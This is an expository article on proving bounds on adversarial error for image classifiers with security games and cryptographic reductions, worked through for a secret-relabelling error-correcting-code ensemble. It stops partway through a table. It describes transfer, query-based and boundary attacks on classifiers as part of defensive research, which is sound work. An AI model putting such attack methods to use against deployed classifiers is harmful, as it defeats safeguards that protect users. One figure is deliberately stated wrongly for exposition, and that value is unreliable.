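# Proving bounds on adversarial error with security games and reductions, for attackers with limited access

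## Adversarial error as a game, and what a reduction proves

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "dog" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. Machine learning produces classifiers by fitting them to labelled examples. Such a classifier can be right on almost every ordinary input and still be easy to fool on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect for deep neural networks in 2013. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one of their images, a photograph of a dog. After pixel changes too faint for a person to see, AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, labels it an ostrich.

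Researchers have since proposed many defences, and others have broken many of them. To avoid this cycle, cryptographers, who also design for hostile users, typically define exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as a break. They then prove that any successful attacker could also solve a problem widely believed to be infeasible. For a classifier, such a proof gives an upper bound on how often an attacker within the stated limits can cause an error.

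### What counts as a successful attack

A classifier h labels inputs x drawn from a distribution D, and c(x) is the true label of x. The standard risk of h is its ordinary error rate, Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)]. Its adversarial risk, or adversarial error, is its error rate when an attacker may first replace x with some x′ within distance b of x, where b is called the perturbation radius. For images, distance is often the largest change to any one pixel. For bit strings, it is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ.

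The literature has not agreed on what "error" means once the input has changed. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare the new output h(x′) with:

- *corrupted instance*: the attacker succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the output differs from the true label of the original input;
- *error region*: the attacker succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the output differs from the true label of the altered input;
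- *prediction change*: the attacker succeeds if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the output differs from what the classifier returned before.

If no alteration within the radius can change the true label, then c(x) = c(x′), and the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions are equivalent. If the classifier was also right on the original input, the prediction-change condition is equivalent to both. The dog photograph satisfies both assumptions, because invisible changes to its pixels do not turn the dog into an ostrich and the classifier labeled the original correctly.

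Outside such cases, the definitions can give very different values. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, the true label is 1 exactly when three particular bits are all 1, and the attacker can flip one bit. A classifier that computes this rule never errs on any input, so its error-region risk is zero. But four of the eight patterns those three bits can take (all ones, or a single zero) are one flip away from the opposite label. The formulas that Diochnos and colleagues derive for rules of this kind therefore give the classifier an adversarial risk of 1/2 under both of the other definitions. A classifier can also look robust under the prediction-based measure when errors are easy to reach. Suppose it outputs 1 only when twenty particular bits are all 1, while the true label is 1 whenever two particular bits are both 1. Changing the classifier's prediction takes about ten flips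 on average, but three flips are always enough to reach an input it misclassifies.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default for this reason. Much of the work on defences instead uses the corrupted-instance condition, which is easier to check because it doesn't require the true label of the altered input. The choice should rarely matter for images and sound, but it matters a good deal for theorems about abstract distributions. Bounds stated under different conditions are not directly comparable.

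All of these definitions, as usually written, also ignore whether anyone could find the adversarial example in a reasonable time. For example, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, define adversarial risk as the probability that *some* close x′ is misclassified. They prove that for a wide family of distributions, every classifier with a constant error rate, even 1%, has a misclassified input close to nearly every input. Where that theorem applies, no training method will remove the adversarial examples, and the remaining hope is that they are hard to find.

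### The security game

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) makes the search for x′ part of the definition. It describes a security game, which is a written protocol between an attacker and a challenger who trains and runs the classifier. The game goes as follows.

1. The challenger draws m labelled examples from D and runs the learning algorithm on them, which yields the classifier h.
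2. The challenger draws a fresh test input x with its label y and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may submit inputs of its choice to h and read the outputs, and may draw further examples from D. It does not see the parameters of h. Cryptographers call this oracle access; in machine learning the usual name is black-box access.
4. The attacker returns an input x′.
5. The challenger checks for a win. If x′ = x, the attacker wins when h(x) ≠ y. If x′ ≠ x, the attacker wins when x′ lies within distance b of x, h(x′) ≠ y, and h(x′) is not the symbol ⋆.

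The symbol ⋆ means that the classifier abstains, or declines to give a label, which it may do because it suspects tampering, for instance. Abstaining on an altered input counts as a successful defence, since the attacker wanted a wrong label and didn't get one, but abstaining on an untouched input counts as an error, because an honest user is left without a label.

Under the split rule, an attacker who returns x unchanged wins exactly as often as the classifier errs on its own. If ⋆ always defeated the attacker, a classifier that abstained on every input would have perfect security, and the risk under attack could be lower than the risk without an attack. For example, a classifier that gives a wrong label on 1% of natural inputs and abstains on another 5% has a standard risk of 6%, but an attacker who changed nothing would win only 1% of the time.

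Some games exclude these natural errors. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) defends a classifier by secretly relabelling its classes. Its game fixes in advance an input that the classifier gets right, and the attacker must alter that input so that the classifier gets it wrong. A winning probability of 2% in this game is therefore in addition to the natural errors, whereas in the game of Garg and colleagues the 2% would include them.

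The winning probability ε of an attacker is its chance of winning over all the randomness in the game: the training examples, the test input, and any coins that the learner or the attacker tosses. Adversarial risk is then the largest winning probability over a class of attackers (strictly the supremum, since there may be no single best one). By changing the class one recovers the older notions. With only the attacker who does nothing, the result is the standard risk. With every attacker who respects the radius b, however long it computes, the result is the existence definition under the corrupted-instance condition, because an unlimited attacker can try every x′ in range. Between them lies the class of attackers who respect b and also fit into a circuit of at most s logic gates. So

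standard risk ≤ adversarial risk against size-s attackers ≤ adversarial risk against unlimited attackers.

A cryptographic defence tries to push the middle quantity down towards the left one while the right one stays high.

Garg and colleagues call a learner computationally robust with risk at most R if, for every polynomial size s(n), its adversarial risk against attackers of that size is at most R(n) plus a negligible term. Here n measures the size of the problem, and a negligible function eventually falls below every inverse polynomial, such as 1/n or 1/n³. At n = 100, 1/n³ is one in a million, while the negligible function 2⁻ⁿ is about 10⁻³⁰. An attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of success will probably succeed at least once in a million tries, but a negligible chance stays negligible after any polynomial number of tries.

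This describes what happens as n grows. A deployed network has a fixed size, and calling a term "negligible" doesn't give its value at that size. Garg and colleagues remark that one can drop the negligible term and state a concrete bound, and that the choice is a matter of style. That may be true for their purposes, but anyone who wants to know the error rate of a particular system needs the concrete bound.

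### Limits on the attacker

Black-box access alone is a weak restriction. Consider again a classifier that outputs 1 when certain bits of its input are all 1, and suppose the attacker does not know which bits. Diochnos and colleagues point out that the attacker can submit the all-ones string with only position 1 changed to 0, then with only position 2 changed to 0, and so on. The output drops to 0 exactly when the changed bit is one that matters, so the attacker learns the entire rule after n queries, one per input bit, without seeing inside the classifier. A security proof therefore has to limit more than the attacker's view of the parameters.

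The strictest limit allows no queries. The attacker can still train its own model on public data, compute an alteration that fools that model, and try it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works because an alteration that fools one model tends to fool others trained for the same task. A milder limit allows only non-adaptive queries, which the attacker must choose before seeing any answers. The n queries in the bit-string example are non-adaptive, so even this limit does not protect a simple enough rule. Adaptive queries, each chosen using earlier answers, help the attacker most.

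In an intermediate arrangement, the attacker submits queries in rounds and may adapt only between rounds. Shi and colleagues report that attacks which train a substitute model on the target's answers succeed with zero to ten rounds. Attacks that instead start from a misclassified input and move along the classifier's boundary towards the original need at least 10,000 adaptive queries. A small cap on rounds therefore rules out the boundary attacks but still allows the substitute-model attacks. A query budget, which caps the total number of queries, has a similar effect. What each query returns also matters. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the predicted label, from score-based attacks, in which the attacker also sees the classifier's confidence.

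Limits on running time or circuit size are separate from limits on access, and a proof may use either without the other. Garg and colleagues let the attacker make as many adaptive queries as a polynomial-size circuit can. Shi and colleagues put no bound on computation in their hardness assumption and rely on random bits that the attacker cannot see. One can also relax either limit, for example by giving the attacker the parameters of h (white-box access) or an oracle for the true labels. A label oracle makes particular sense under the error-region condition, since the attacker's goal is defined in terms of c(x′).

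Certified robustness, the better-known kind of proof in this area, needs none of these limits. Along with its label for x, a certified classifier returns a radius within which it classifies every x′ correctly. No adversarial example exists inside that radius, so the attacker's speed, knowledge and query count don't matter. But the radius can be too small. Garg and colleagues observed in 2019 that alterations larger than the certified radius could still fool classifiers while looking the same to a person. A game-based bound might cover larger alterations because its guarantee is weaker. It allows misclassified inputs all around x, provided that attackers in the class seldom find one. It also usually depends on an unproved assumption, and it is an average over test inputs, whereas a certificate applies to a single input.

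### A reduction, worked through

A reduction connects the assumption to the bound. It is a procedure that turns any successful attack on the system into a solution of the problem assumed to be hard. The standard textbook example is Leslie Lamport's one-time signature. A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Lamport's scheme needs only a one-way function f, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. That is, given y = f(z) for a random z, no feasible algorithm finds any input that f maps to y, except with tiny probability.

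To prepare to sign one n-bit message, the signer picks 2n random strings as the secret key, two for each bit position, labelled 0 and 1. The public key is the value of f on each string. To sign, the signer reveals the string at each position whose label matches the message bit. Anyone can check the signature by applying f to the revealed strings and comparing the results with the public key.

Now suppose a forger, after seeing the signature on one message of its choice, can produce a valid signature on a different message with probability ε. Someone who wants to invert f on a given value y can put this forger to work:

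1. Pick one of the 2n slots in the public key at random and put y there. Fill the other slots honestly, by choosing random strings and applying f to them.
2. Give the forger this public key. It looks exactly like a genuine one, so the forger behaves as usual.
3. When the forger asks for its one signature, reveal the required strings. If the message calls for the string behind y, which nobody has, give up.
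4. If the forger returns a valid signature on a new message, look at the slot that holds y. If the new signature opens that slot, it contains a string that f maps to y, and the inversion has succeeded.

The new message differs from the old one in at least one bit, so a valid forgery must open at least one slot that the first signature left closed. There are 2n slots and the forger cannot tell which one holds y, so y is in a newly opened slot with probability at least 1/(2n). The procedure therefore inverts f with probability at least ε/(2n).

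The contrapositive is a security guarantee. If no algorithm with about the forger's running time can invert f with probability above ε′, then no forger can succeed with probability above 2nε′. For 256-bit messages the factor is 512, or 2⁹, so if we assume that inversion succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰, forgery succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁷¹. The argument does not depend on how the forger works, so it also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet, which testing against known attacks cannot do. For a classifier, the attacker in the security game takes the forger's place, and the reduction has to turn a misclassified x′ into a solution of the hard problem.

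The proof shows that either the system is secure or the assumption is false, as Naor put it in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), but it does not show which.

### How much a reduction can lose

The factor of 512 above is mild. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019), a survey of the pair's fifteen years of criticism of such proofs, gives a general measure of the loss. Suppose an attack on the system takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into an algorithm that solves the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The tightness gap is T′ε/(Tε′). A gap near 1 means that breaking the system is about as hard as solving the problem. With a gap of 2⁴⁰, the proof guarantees only that breaking the system is at least 2⁻⁴⁰ times as hard. If the best algorithm for the problem needs 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof then guarantees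 only that an attack needs at least 2⁸⁸ steps.

Gaps can be far larger. Koblitz and Menezes cite an analysis that found a gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ at reasonable parameters for a well-known theorem in lattice cryptography, which underlies several proposed replacements for today's public-key systems. No computer will ever carry out 2⁵⁰⁴ steps, so at those parameters the theorem does not rule out any realistic attack. The reduction is still valid as a statement about what happens as the problem size grows.

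A large gap does not necessarily mean that the system is weak, since a better proof may exist, but sometimes an attack exploits the gap. The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS gave an asymptotic reduction, then chose parameters for a security level of 2¹²⁸ based on the best known attacks on the underlying problem. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha described an attack that would forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ operations. That is too many to carry out in practice but far fewer than the claimed 2¹²⁸, and the attack does not contradict the reduction.

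A reduction that multiplies the bound by a large factor is a bigger problem for classifiers in one respect, because the useful result is a bound on a probability, which is worthless once it reaches 1. If an assumption caps ε′ at 2⁻³⁰ and the reduction multiplies it by 2⁴⁰, the bound on the attacker's winning probability is 1,024.

A proof also covers only the game it was written for. In 2009 Lindell published a security proof for the method by which two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key. Nine years later Biham and Neumann broke the method on all Bluetooth implementations, leaving both devices with a key known to the attacker in a quarter of runs. In this method, each device sends the other a point on a curve. Koblitz and Menezes trace the failure to the check for tampering, which used both coordinates of the point in Lindell's version but only one in the real protocol. A similar problem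 arises in machine learning from the choice of which alterations to allow. According to Shi and colleagues, attackers defeated some robustly trained classifiers by altering inputs in ways that their training had not covered.

### Which assumptions deserve trust

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but cryptographers assume they do. The assumption is simple and old, many people have tried and failed to invert the leading candidates, and much else in cryptography would fail if it were false. It also doesn't refer to any particular system built on it.

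Other assumptions lack that independence. Naor illustrates the danger with a conversation between two cryptographers, Alice and Bob. Alice has invented a signature scheme whose security rests on a new function, a new hash, and the assumption that someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot produce another one. Bob may well wonder whether this is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, complained that such assumptions had multiplied and were often hard to separate from the constructions that used them. They proposed relying on hardness assumptions that are independent of the construction.

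Garg and colleagues build a classifier that checks digital signatures on its inputs, and its security rests on ordinary cryptography. Shi and colleagues instead make a new assumption about how networks behave when trained on secretly relabelled data. This is not circular, because the assumption concerns a single component that the attacker cannot query, and their proof extends the protection to the whole ensemble. They reasonably defend the assumption by arguing that the component is easier to test than the full system, but the guarantee is then only as good as those tests.

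Naor himself proposed grading assumptions by how easily someone could show them to be false. Suppose we assume that no algorithm within a given time limit succeeds with probability above ε. To test this, we could publish a challenge that people could solve if the assumption were false. The grade depends on how large the challenge must be and how much work it takes to check a claimed solution.

An assumption is *efficiently falsifiable* if the work of setting and checking the challenge grows only with log(1/ε). The assumption that factoring large numbers is hard is one example. An assumption is *falsifiable* if the work may grow with 1/ε. This is the best Naor could show for a general one-way function f, using a challenge that publishes about 1/ε values of f and asks for an inverse of any one of them. At ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, log(1/ε) is 40 and 1/ε is about a trillion. An assumption is *somewhat falsifiable*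 if checking a claimed break may require running the claimant's program to see whether it succeeds. "This signature scheme is secure" is in this category because a forger chooses its queries as it goes, and a fixed challenge cannot reproduce that interaction. Some assumptions fit none of these categories. For example, one assumption holds that any program which outputs a certain pair of numbers must in some sense "know" a secret exponent linking them, and it is unclear what would count as a refutation.

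By this standard, a proof is useful when it bases a claim that is hard to refute on an assumption that is easier to refute. Garg and colleagues note that the robustness of a learner, as their game defines it, is itself falsifiable in Naor's sense, provided the learning algorithm runs in polynomial time and someone can sample the data efficiently. Anyone who claims to have an attack can demonstrate it by playing the game and winning noticeably more often than R. Photographs have no exact sampler, but a large enough pool of independent examples will do. Since the attacker chooses its queries during the game, the claim of robustness seems to belong in the "somewhat falsifiable" grade, alongside the security of signature schemes.

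Naor noted that his grades ignore how long and how hard people have tried to refute an assumption. That omission is important for classifiers, because a claim about a new kind of trained network may be easy to test and still have faced only the attacks its designers thought to run.

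## An ensemble with secretly relabelled classes: the construction and its two games

Shi, Hsu and Bishop published the first version of their defence in June 2019 and revised it in February 2020. The classifier's owner trains many two-class models, each on a different random grouping of the original classes, and keeps the groupings as a secret key. An attacker who wants the classifier to label a photograph of a dog as a frog must alter the photograph to fool most of these models at once, without knowing which classes any of them separates.

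### What the attacker knows

The classifier runs on a server. A user submits an input and gets back a label or the abstention symbol ⋆, with no confidence score. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, but knows neither the random bits that fixed the groupings nor the trained parameters, which depend on those bits.

Cryptographers have long designed ciphers this way, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. *Bridging Machine Learning and Cryptography in Defence Against Adversarial Attacks* had already proposed a keyed defence for neural networks on this principle in 2018. In the scheme of Shi and colleagues, the random bits are the key, and nearly any draw of them should serve as well as any other. But changing the key takes much more work than it does for a cipher, because the bits determine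 what each model learns. An owner who suspects a leak has to retrain all the models.

The owner also has to trust whoever operates the server. Many services run on cloud platforms such as Amazon's, as Shi (2020) points out in *Cryptographic approaches to security and optimization in machine learning*, a doctoral dissertation that includes this work. The platform's operator could read the code and the secret bits, and the proof does not cover an attacker who has them.

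### One secret classifier and its game

Let N be the number of classes. For each class i, the owner tosses a fair coin to choose a sign z_i, either +1 or −1, and writes the N signs as a string z. The owner then replaces every training label i with z_i and trains an ordinary two-class model, f_z, on the relabelled data. This model is a random binary classifier. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes. One draw might put aeroplanes, cats, frogs and ships on the positive side and the other six classes on the negative side, and the next draw would probably split them quite differently.

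Shi and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two labels throughout the training data swaps the trained model's outputs and changes nothing else. Since z and −z are equally likely, the output on any fixed input is then +1 with probability 1/2. Someone who doesn't know z therefore learns nothing about an input's class from a single output of f_z.

The game for one such classifier goes as follows.

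1. The attacker receives an input x of class y and a target class t.
2. The attacker learns the signs of these two classes, say z_y = +1 and z_t = −1. The other N − 2 signs stay hidden.
3. Without submitting any query to f_z, the attacker chooses a perturbation ρ, the change it will make to x.
4. The attack succeeds if f_z(x + ρ) = −1.

The failure rate δ of a perturbation is the probability, over the hidden signs, that it does not flip the output. An attacker solves the game with failure rate δ if its perturbation succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ.

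Revealing two of the signs restricts the game to the relevant cases, where the two signs differ. If dogs and frogs had the same sign, making a dog look more like a frog to the model would not be expected to change the output. Because the learning algorithm is symmetric, the attacker learns nothing useful in step 2 except that the two signs differ.

The hardness assumption, which Shi and colleagues call Assumption 1, is that there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, once N is large enough, every attacker who plays this game fails with probability at least δ. δ may depend on the data and the learning algorithm, but it must be the same for all attackers and every pair of classes.

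Assumption 1 does not limit the attacker's computing time. The attacker commits to ρ with no information about the N − 2 hidden signs, so the game would be the same if the challenger chose them at random after seeing ρ. An attacker with unlimited time could train a model for every setting of the hidden signs and search for the single perturbation that flips the largest share of these models. Assumption 1 requires even that perturbation to fail on a fraction δ of the settings. It is therefore a claim about how differently networks behave when they learn different groupings, and its truth does not depend on how fast computers are. By contrast, the assumption that a function is one-way can hold only against attackers with limited time, since an unlimited attacker can invert any function by trying all inputs.

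The assumption is also asymptotic in the number of classes, N, and real classifiers often have few. With ten classes, eight signs are hidden, so there are only 2⁸ = 256 possible models, and a well-equipped attacker can train all of them. Finding the best single perturbation exactly would still be hard, but at this size the unlimited attacker is not far from a real one. A statement about all sufficiently large N also gives no value of δ for N = 10, so δ has to be measured. On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues found that the assumption held for most pairs of classes but failed for some, such as dogs altered to pass as frogs.

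The perturbation radius b enters only through this assumption, and the owner never uses it when building the classifier. A larger radius gives the attacker more perturbations to choose from, so the δ that one can reasonably assume shrinks as b grows. If b were unlimited, the attacker could replace the dog with a photograph of a frog.

### From one classifier to an ensemble

A two-class model cannot name one of ten classes by itself, so Shi and colleagues combine many such models using error-correcting output codes. Dietterich and Bakiri introduced this technique in the 1990s, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, to make ordinary classifiers more accurate. Each class gets a codeword, a string of M bits, and a separate model learns to predict each bit. The M predictions for a new input form another string, and the classifier returns the class whose codeword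 is nearest in Hamming distance.

If any two codewords differ in at least d places, the nearest codeword is still the right one after up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong predictions. For the ten handwritten digits, Dietterich and Bakiri give a 15-bit code with d = 7, which tolerates three errors. The more usual arrangement of one model per class can't correct any errors, because any two codewords differ in only two places. Error-correcting codes moderately improved accuracy on the task of predicting how the letters in English words are pronounced. Decision trees with such a code got 74.3% of letters right, compared with 70.0% for a single tree that chose among all the classes directly.

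The same redundancy has not worked well as a defence when the code is public, even though an attacker has to fool several models instead of one. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, report that one such defence scored 57.4% on attacked CIFAR-10 images in 2019. A year later, attacks designed for that defence brought its accuracy below 5% with the same perturbation radius. Their own ensemble of 16 entirely separate networks kept 26.4% accuracy against the strongest attack of that radius, compared with 1.4% when groups of four networks shared most of their layers. Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, learned the code from the data instead, and their best model kept 14.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard iterative attack. In all these tests the attacker could see the networks and the code.

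Shi and colleagues also train separate networks, but they draw the code at random and keep it secret. The owner fills an N by M matrix Z with independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1. Row i is the codeword of class i. Column j assigns a sign to every class, so it defines a random binary classifier f_j, which the owner trains as before. To label an input, the server computes all M outputs and finds the nearest codeword. If the outputs differ from it in at most rM places, where r is a threshold the owner sets, the server returns the codeword's class. Otherwise it returns ⋆.

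A random code would be a reasonable choice even if secrecy didn't matter. Two random codewords differ in about half their places, and Berger's *Error-Correcting Output Coding for Text Classification* proves a bound on how far below half the closest pair is likely to fall. For ten classes and 1,000 columns, the probability is at least 0.9999 that every pair differs in at least 308 places.

### A small example by hand

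Suppose there are four classes and eight columns, and the coin flips come out like this.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | − |
| dog | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| ship | − | − | − | − | − | − | + | − |
| truck | − | + | − | + | + | − | − | + |

Model 1 learns to tell cats and dogs from ships and trucks, model 3 learns to tell cats from everything else, and so on. Any two codewords differ in four or five places. With r = 1/8, the server accepts at most one wrong bit.

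A user submits an ordinary photograph of a cat. Seven models output the correct bit and model 8 outputs the wrong one, so the outputs are + − + + + − + +. This string differs from the codeword for cat in one place, from the one for truck in four, from ship in five and from dog in six. One error is within the threshold, so the server returns "cat".

Now an attacker alters the photograph. If this flips the output of model 1, the outputs are two places from "cat" and three from "truck", and the server abstains. If it flips the outputs of models 1 and 3, they are three places from "cat" and two from "truck". A server that always chose the nearest codeword would return "truck", but this one still abstains. The attacker wins by flipping the outputs of models 1, 2 and 7, which leaves them one place from "truck".

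Three flips were enough only because model 8 had already made an error that favoured "truck". If all eight models had been right about the original photograph, the attacker would have needed four flips to reach "truck" and three to reach "ship", whose codeword is closer to that of "cat". The attacker has to cause these flips without seeing the table.

Columns 2 and 7 in the table are opposites. Under the symmetry assumption, their models are the same model with the sign reversed, so any alteration that flips one flips the other. The attacker above therefore had to fool only two different models. Such overlap is unavoidable with so few classes. Dietterich and Bakiri count at most 2^(k−1) − 1 useful columns for k classes, because a column and its opposite define the same task and a column with only one sign defines none. That makes 7 columns for four classes and 511 for ten, so an ensemble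 of 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 must also contain repeats.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold makes the attacker's task harder. Suppose M = 1,000 and the codewords of two classes, y and t, differ in 500 places. To get the label t with r = 0.1, the attacker must bring the outputs within 100 places of t's codeword, so it must flip at least 400 of those 500 models, or 80%, if they all start out right. With r = 0.2, it must flip only 60%. In general, the attacker can fail on a fraction 2r of the models that separate the two classes.

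But the owner cannot set r as low as they like, because the models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. For a given natural input, let p be the fraction of all possible relabellings under which the trained model gets that input's bit wrong. The columns are independent draws, so about pM of the M bits will be wrong. If p = 0.05 and M = 1,000, that is about 50 wrong bits, give or take 7. With r = 0.1, the server accepts up to 100 errors and will almost never abstain on this input. With r = 0.04, it accepts only 40 and abstains about nine times in ten. Abstaining on an untouched input counts as an error, so r has to exceed the per-bit error rate by some margin.

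Adding models does not fix this. A larger M brings the share of wrong bits closer to p but does not change p, so a large ensemble will reject an unusual photograph with p = 0.15 more reliably than a small one will. In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for a different decoder, which combines the models' probability estimates. If the models' errors are independent, the excess error, meaning the error rate above that of the best possible classifier, falls exponentially as the codewords move apart. If part of the error comes from the classes themselves, and so affects every model that groups them in the same way, some excess error remains whatever the code. They compared two codes on 8 to 12 classes from CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The code whose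 codewords were 2.5 to 4.5 times as far apart had an error rate 0.2 percentage points higher.

The owner thus needs a threshold r above p, while the attacker can succeed only if its failure rate on the separating models is at most about 2r. For the defence to work in a large ensemble, r must lie between p and δ/2, where δ is the failure rate that Assumption 1 guarantees. If the models get 5% of their bits wrong on natural inputs, a suitable threshold exists only if even the best perturbation fails on more than 10% of relabellings. More accurate models allow a lower r. Shi therefore remarks that the bound on adversarial error gets tighter as ordinary accuracy improves, whereas in other defences improving one tends to worsen the other.

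### The game against the whole ensemble

In the second game, the attacker can now query the server. The game has two rounds and starts with an input x of class y that the ensemble labels correctly. In the first round, the attacker submits Q non-adaptive queries and receives a label or an abstention for each. In the second round, it uses those answers to choose a perturbation ρ. The attacker wins if the server's output on x + ρ is neither y nor ⋆, which means that the outputs of the M models are within rM places of another class's codeword. Its probability of winning, ε, is taken over the coin flips in Z.

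The attacker gets some answers in this game, unlike in the first. Shi and colleagues prove that its chance of winning is still limited if Assumption 1 holds.

The game requires the attacker to fix all queries in advance, which excludes many adaptive attacks. For example, an adaptive attacker could start from a photograph that the server labels "dog" and degrade it step by step until the answer changes to ⋆. At that point a single model's vote decides the answer, and the attacker could use further queries there to learn about individual columns of Z.

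Shi and colleagues narrowed their description of the result accordingly. In the first version's abstract they offered a technique for turning any classifier into a "computationally secure classifier", but in the revised abstract they claim a provable guarantee against black-box transfer attacks. The later wording is more accurate, because the hardness assumption doesn't limit computation and "computationally secure" wrongly suggested protection against any feasible attacker, including those who choose their queries adaptively.

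## The proof that attacking the ensemble means attacking one secret classifier

In their Theorem 4, Shi and colleagues argue that anyone who can beat the whole ensemble can also beat a single random binary classifier without querying it. Suppose an attacker makes Q non-adaptive queries and wins the ensemble game with probability ε. The theorem then gives a procedure for computing a perturbation whose failure rate against one secret classifier satisfies

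δ < 2(r + √(ln(1/ε) / (2M))).

Here M is the number of models and r is the threshold, the share of wrong bits that the server tolerates before it abstains. If M = 500, r = 0.05, and the attacker wins one game in a thousand, the right-hand side is 0.27, so the attacker's perturbation must flip the output of a fresh secret classifier at least 73% of the time.

The guarantee is the same statement read backwards. If Assumption 1 holds, so that every perturbation has a failure rate of at least δ, and if r is below δ/2, then

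ε < exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

According to a formula in Shi's dissertation, the probability that the procedure fails grows in proportion to Q and shrinks exponentially with M. For ten classes, 500 models, r = 0.05 and a million queries, the formula gives about 10⁻⁹⁸. This figure is wrong, but accepting it for now makes the rest of the proof easier to follow.

In Lamport's signature scheme, an attacker who forges signatures with probability ε can be turned into one who inverts the one-way function with the smaller probability ε/(2n). Here the success probability goes up instead, because an attacker who beats the ensemble 0.1% of the time can be turned into one who beats a single classifier 73% of the time. The ensemble attacker has to fool hundreds of models at once, and a perturbation that fools each model only fairly often will almost never do that.

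Cryptographers call this hardness amplification. *General Hardness Amplification of Predicates and Puzzles* (Holenstein and Schoenebeck, 2010) describes a result of Canetti and colleagues for puzzles whose solutions the solver may be unable to check. If no efficient algorithm solves one puzzle with probability above 0.7, then none solves ten together with probability noticeably above 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Later results, including Holenstein and Schoenebeck's own, cover the case where the solver needs only a certain share of the puzzles, as the attacker here needs only a certain share of the models. Holenstein and Schoenebeck remark that such statements are often hard to prove, though they look obvious. A solver who sees all the puzzles together need not treat them separately, and a proof has to rule out any gain from that.

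### The reduction step by step

The procedure hides the classifier under attack among others that it has made itself.

1. Take the secret classifier f₁, which nobody may query, and treat it as the first column of an ensemble.
2. Draw random signs for the other M − 1 columns and train a model on each, using the public data and the public learning algorithm.
3. Run the ensemble attacker. Answer its Q queries with the M − 1 home-made models alone, leaving out f₁.
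4. Take the perturbation ρ that the attacker returns and use it against f₁.

Step 2 may mean training 499 networks. This costs the guarantee nothing, because Assumption 1 does not limit the attacker's computing time.

Step 3 is the delicate one because one of the M votes is missing, yet the answers the attacker receives must match those of a genuine ensemble, the only case in which its winning probability is known. The missing vote matters only when the other votes leave the result at the threshold, where one more wrong bit turns a label into ⋆. Lemma A.1 in Shi and colleagues' paper gives an upper bound on the probability of this, which they calculate to be very small.

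The proof then applies the same lemma again, this time to every column. If the answers do not depend on column j, then neither does ρ, because the attacker computes ρ from the answers. The result is the same as if the owner had tossed the coins for column j after the attacker chose ρ, as in Assumption 1. Each column is then an independent trial of the same perturbation.

In one trial, let y be the true class and t the class the attacker wants. On average, y and t have the same sign in half of the columns, and the proof counts these as successes for the attacker. In the other half the signs differ, and ρ fails with probability at least δ. A column therefore disagrees with t's codeword with probability at least δ/2, and the attacker wins only if at most rM columns disagree. With M = 500 models, δ = 0.3 and r = 0.05, at least 75 disagreements are expected, but the server accepts at most 25.

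Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this shortfall. If M independent yes-or-no trials each succeed with probability q, the chance that the share of successes is q − α or lower is at most exp(−2Mα²). Setting q = δ/2 and α = δ/2 − r gives the bound in the theorem.

The written proof makes two slips on the way, both repairable. The calculation above concerns one target class t, but the game lets the attacker win with any wrong label. To cover all of them, the proof adds up the probabilities for the N − 1 other classes (a union bound), and then drops the factor N − 1 from the result. With the factor restored, the bound is

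ε ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

The other slip concerns natural errors. Shi and colleagues formally define the single-classifier game so that a perturbation succeeds when it *changes* the output, but the proof needs the probability that the output *equals* the target's sign. The two differ when the model was already wrong about the untouched input, because the output then has the target's sign without any perturbation. Someone who measures δ by counting changed outputs therefore has to replace δ with δ − p, where p is the share of the separating models that start out wrong. The game as described earlier doesn't need this correction, because the attacker wins whenever the output is −1.

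### The bound in numbers

For ten classes, δ = 0.3 and r = 0.05, the margin δ/2 − r is 0.1 and the theorem's bound is exp(−0.02M). Instead of using Hoeffding's inequality, the last column of the table gives the exact binomial probability that at most rM of M columns disagree when each disagrees with probability 0.15.

| Models M | Theorem as stated | With the factor N − 1 = 9 | Exact binomial, with the factor |
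|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.53 | 4.7 (no bound) | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.2 (no bound) | 0.014 |
| 128 | 0.077 | 0.70 | 0.0018 |
| 500 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

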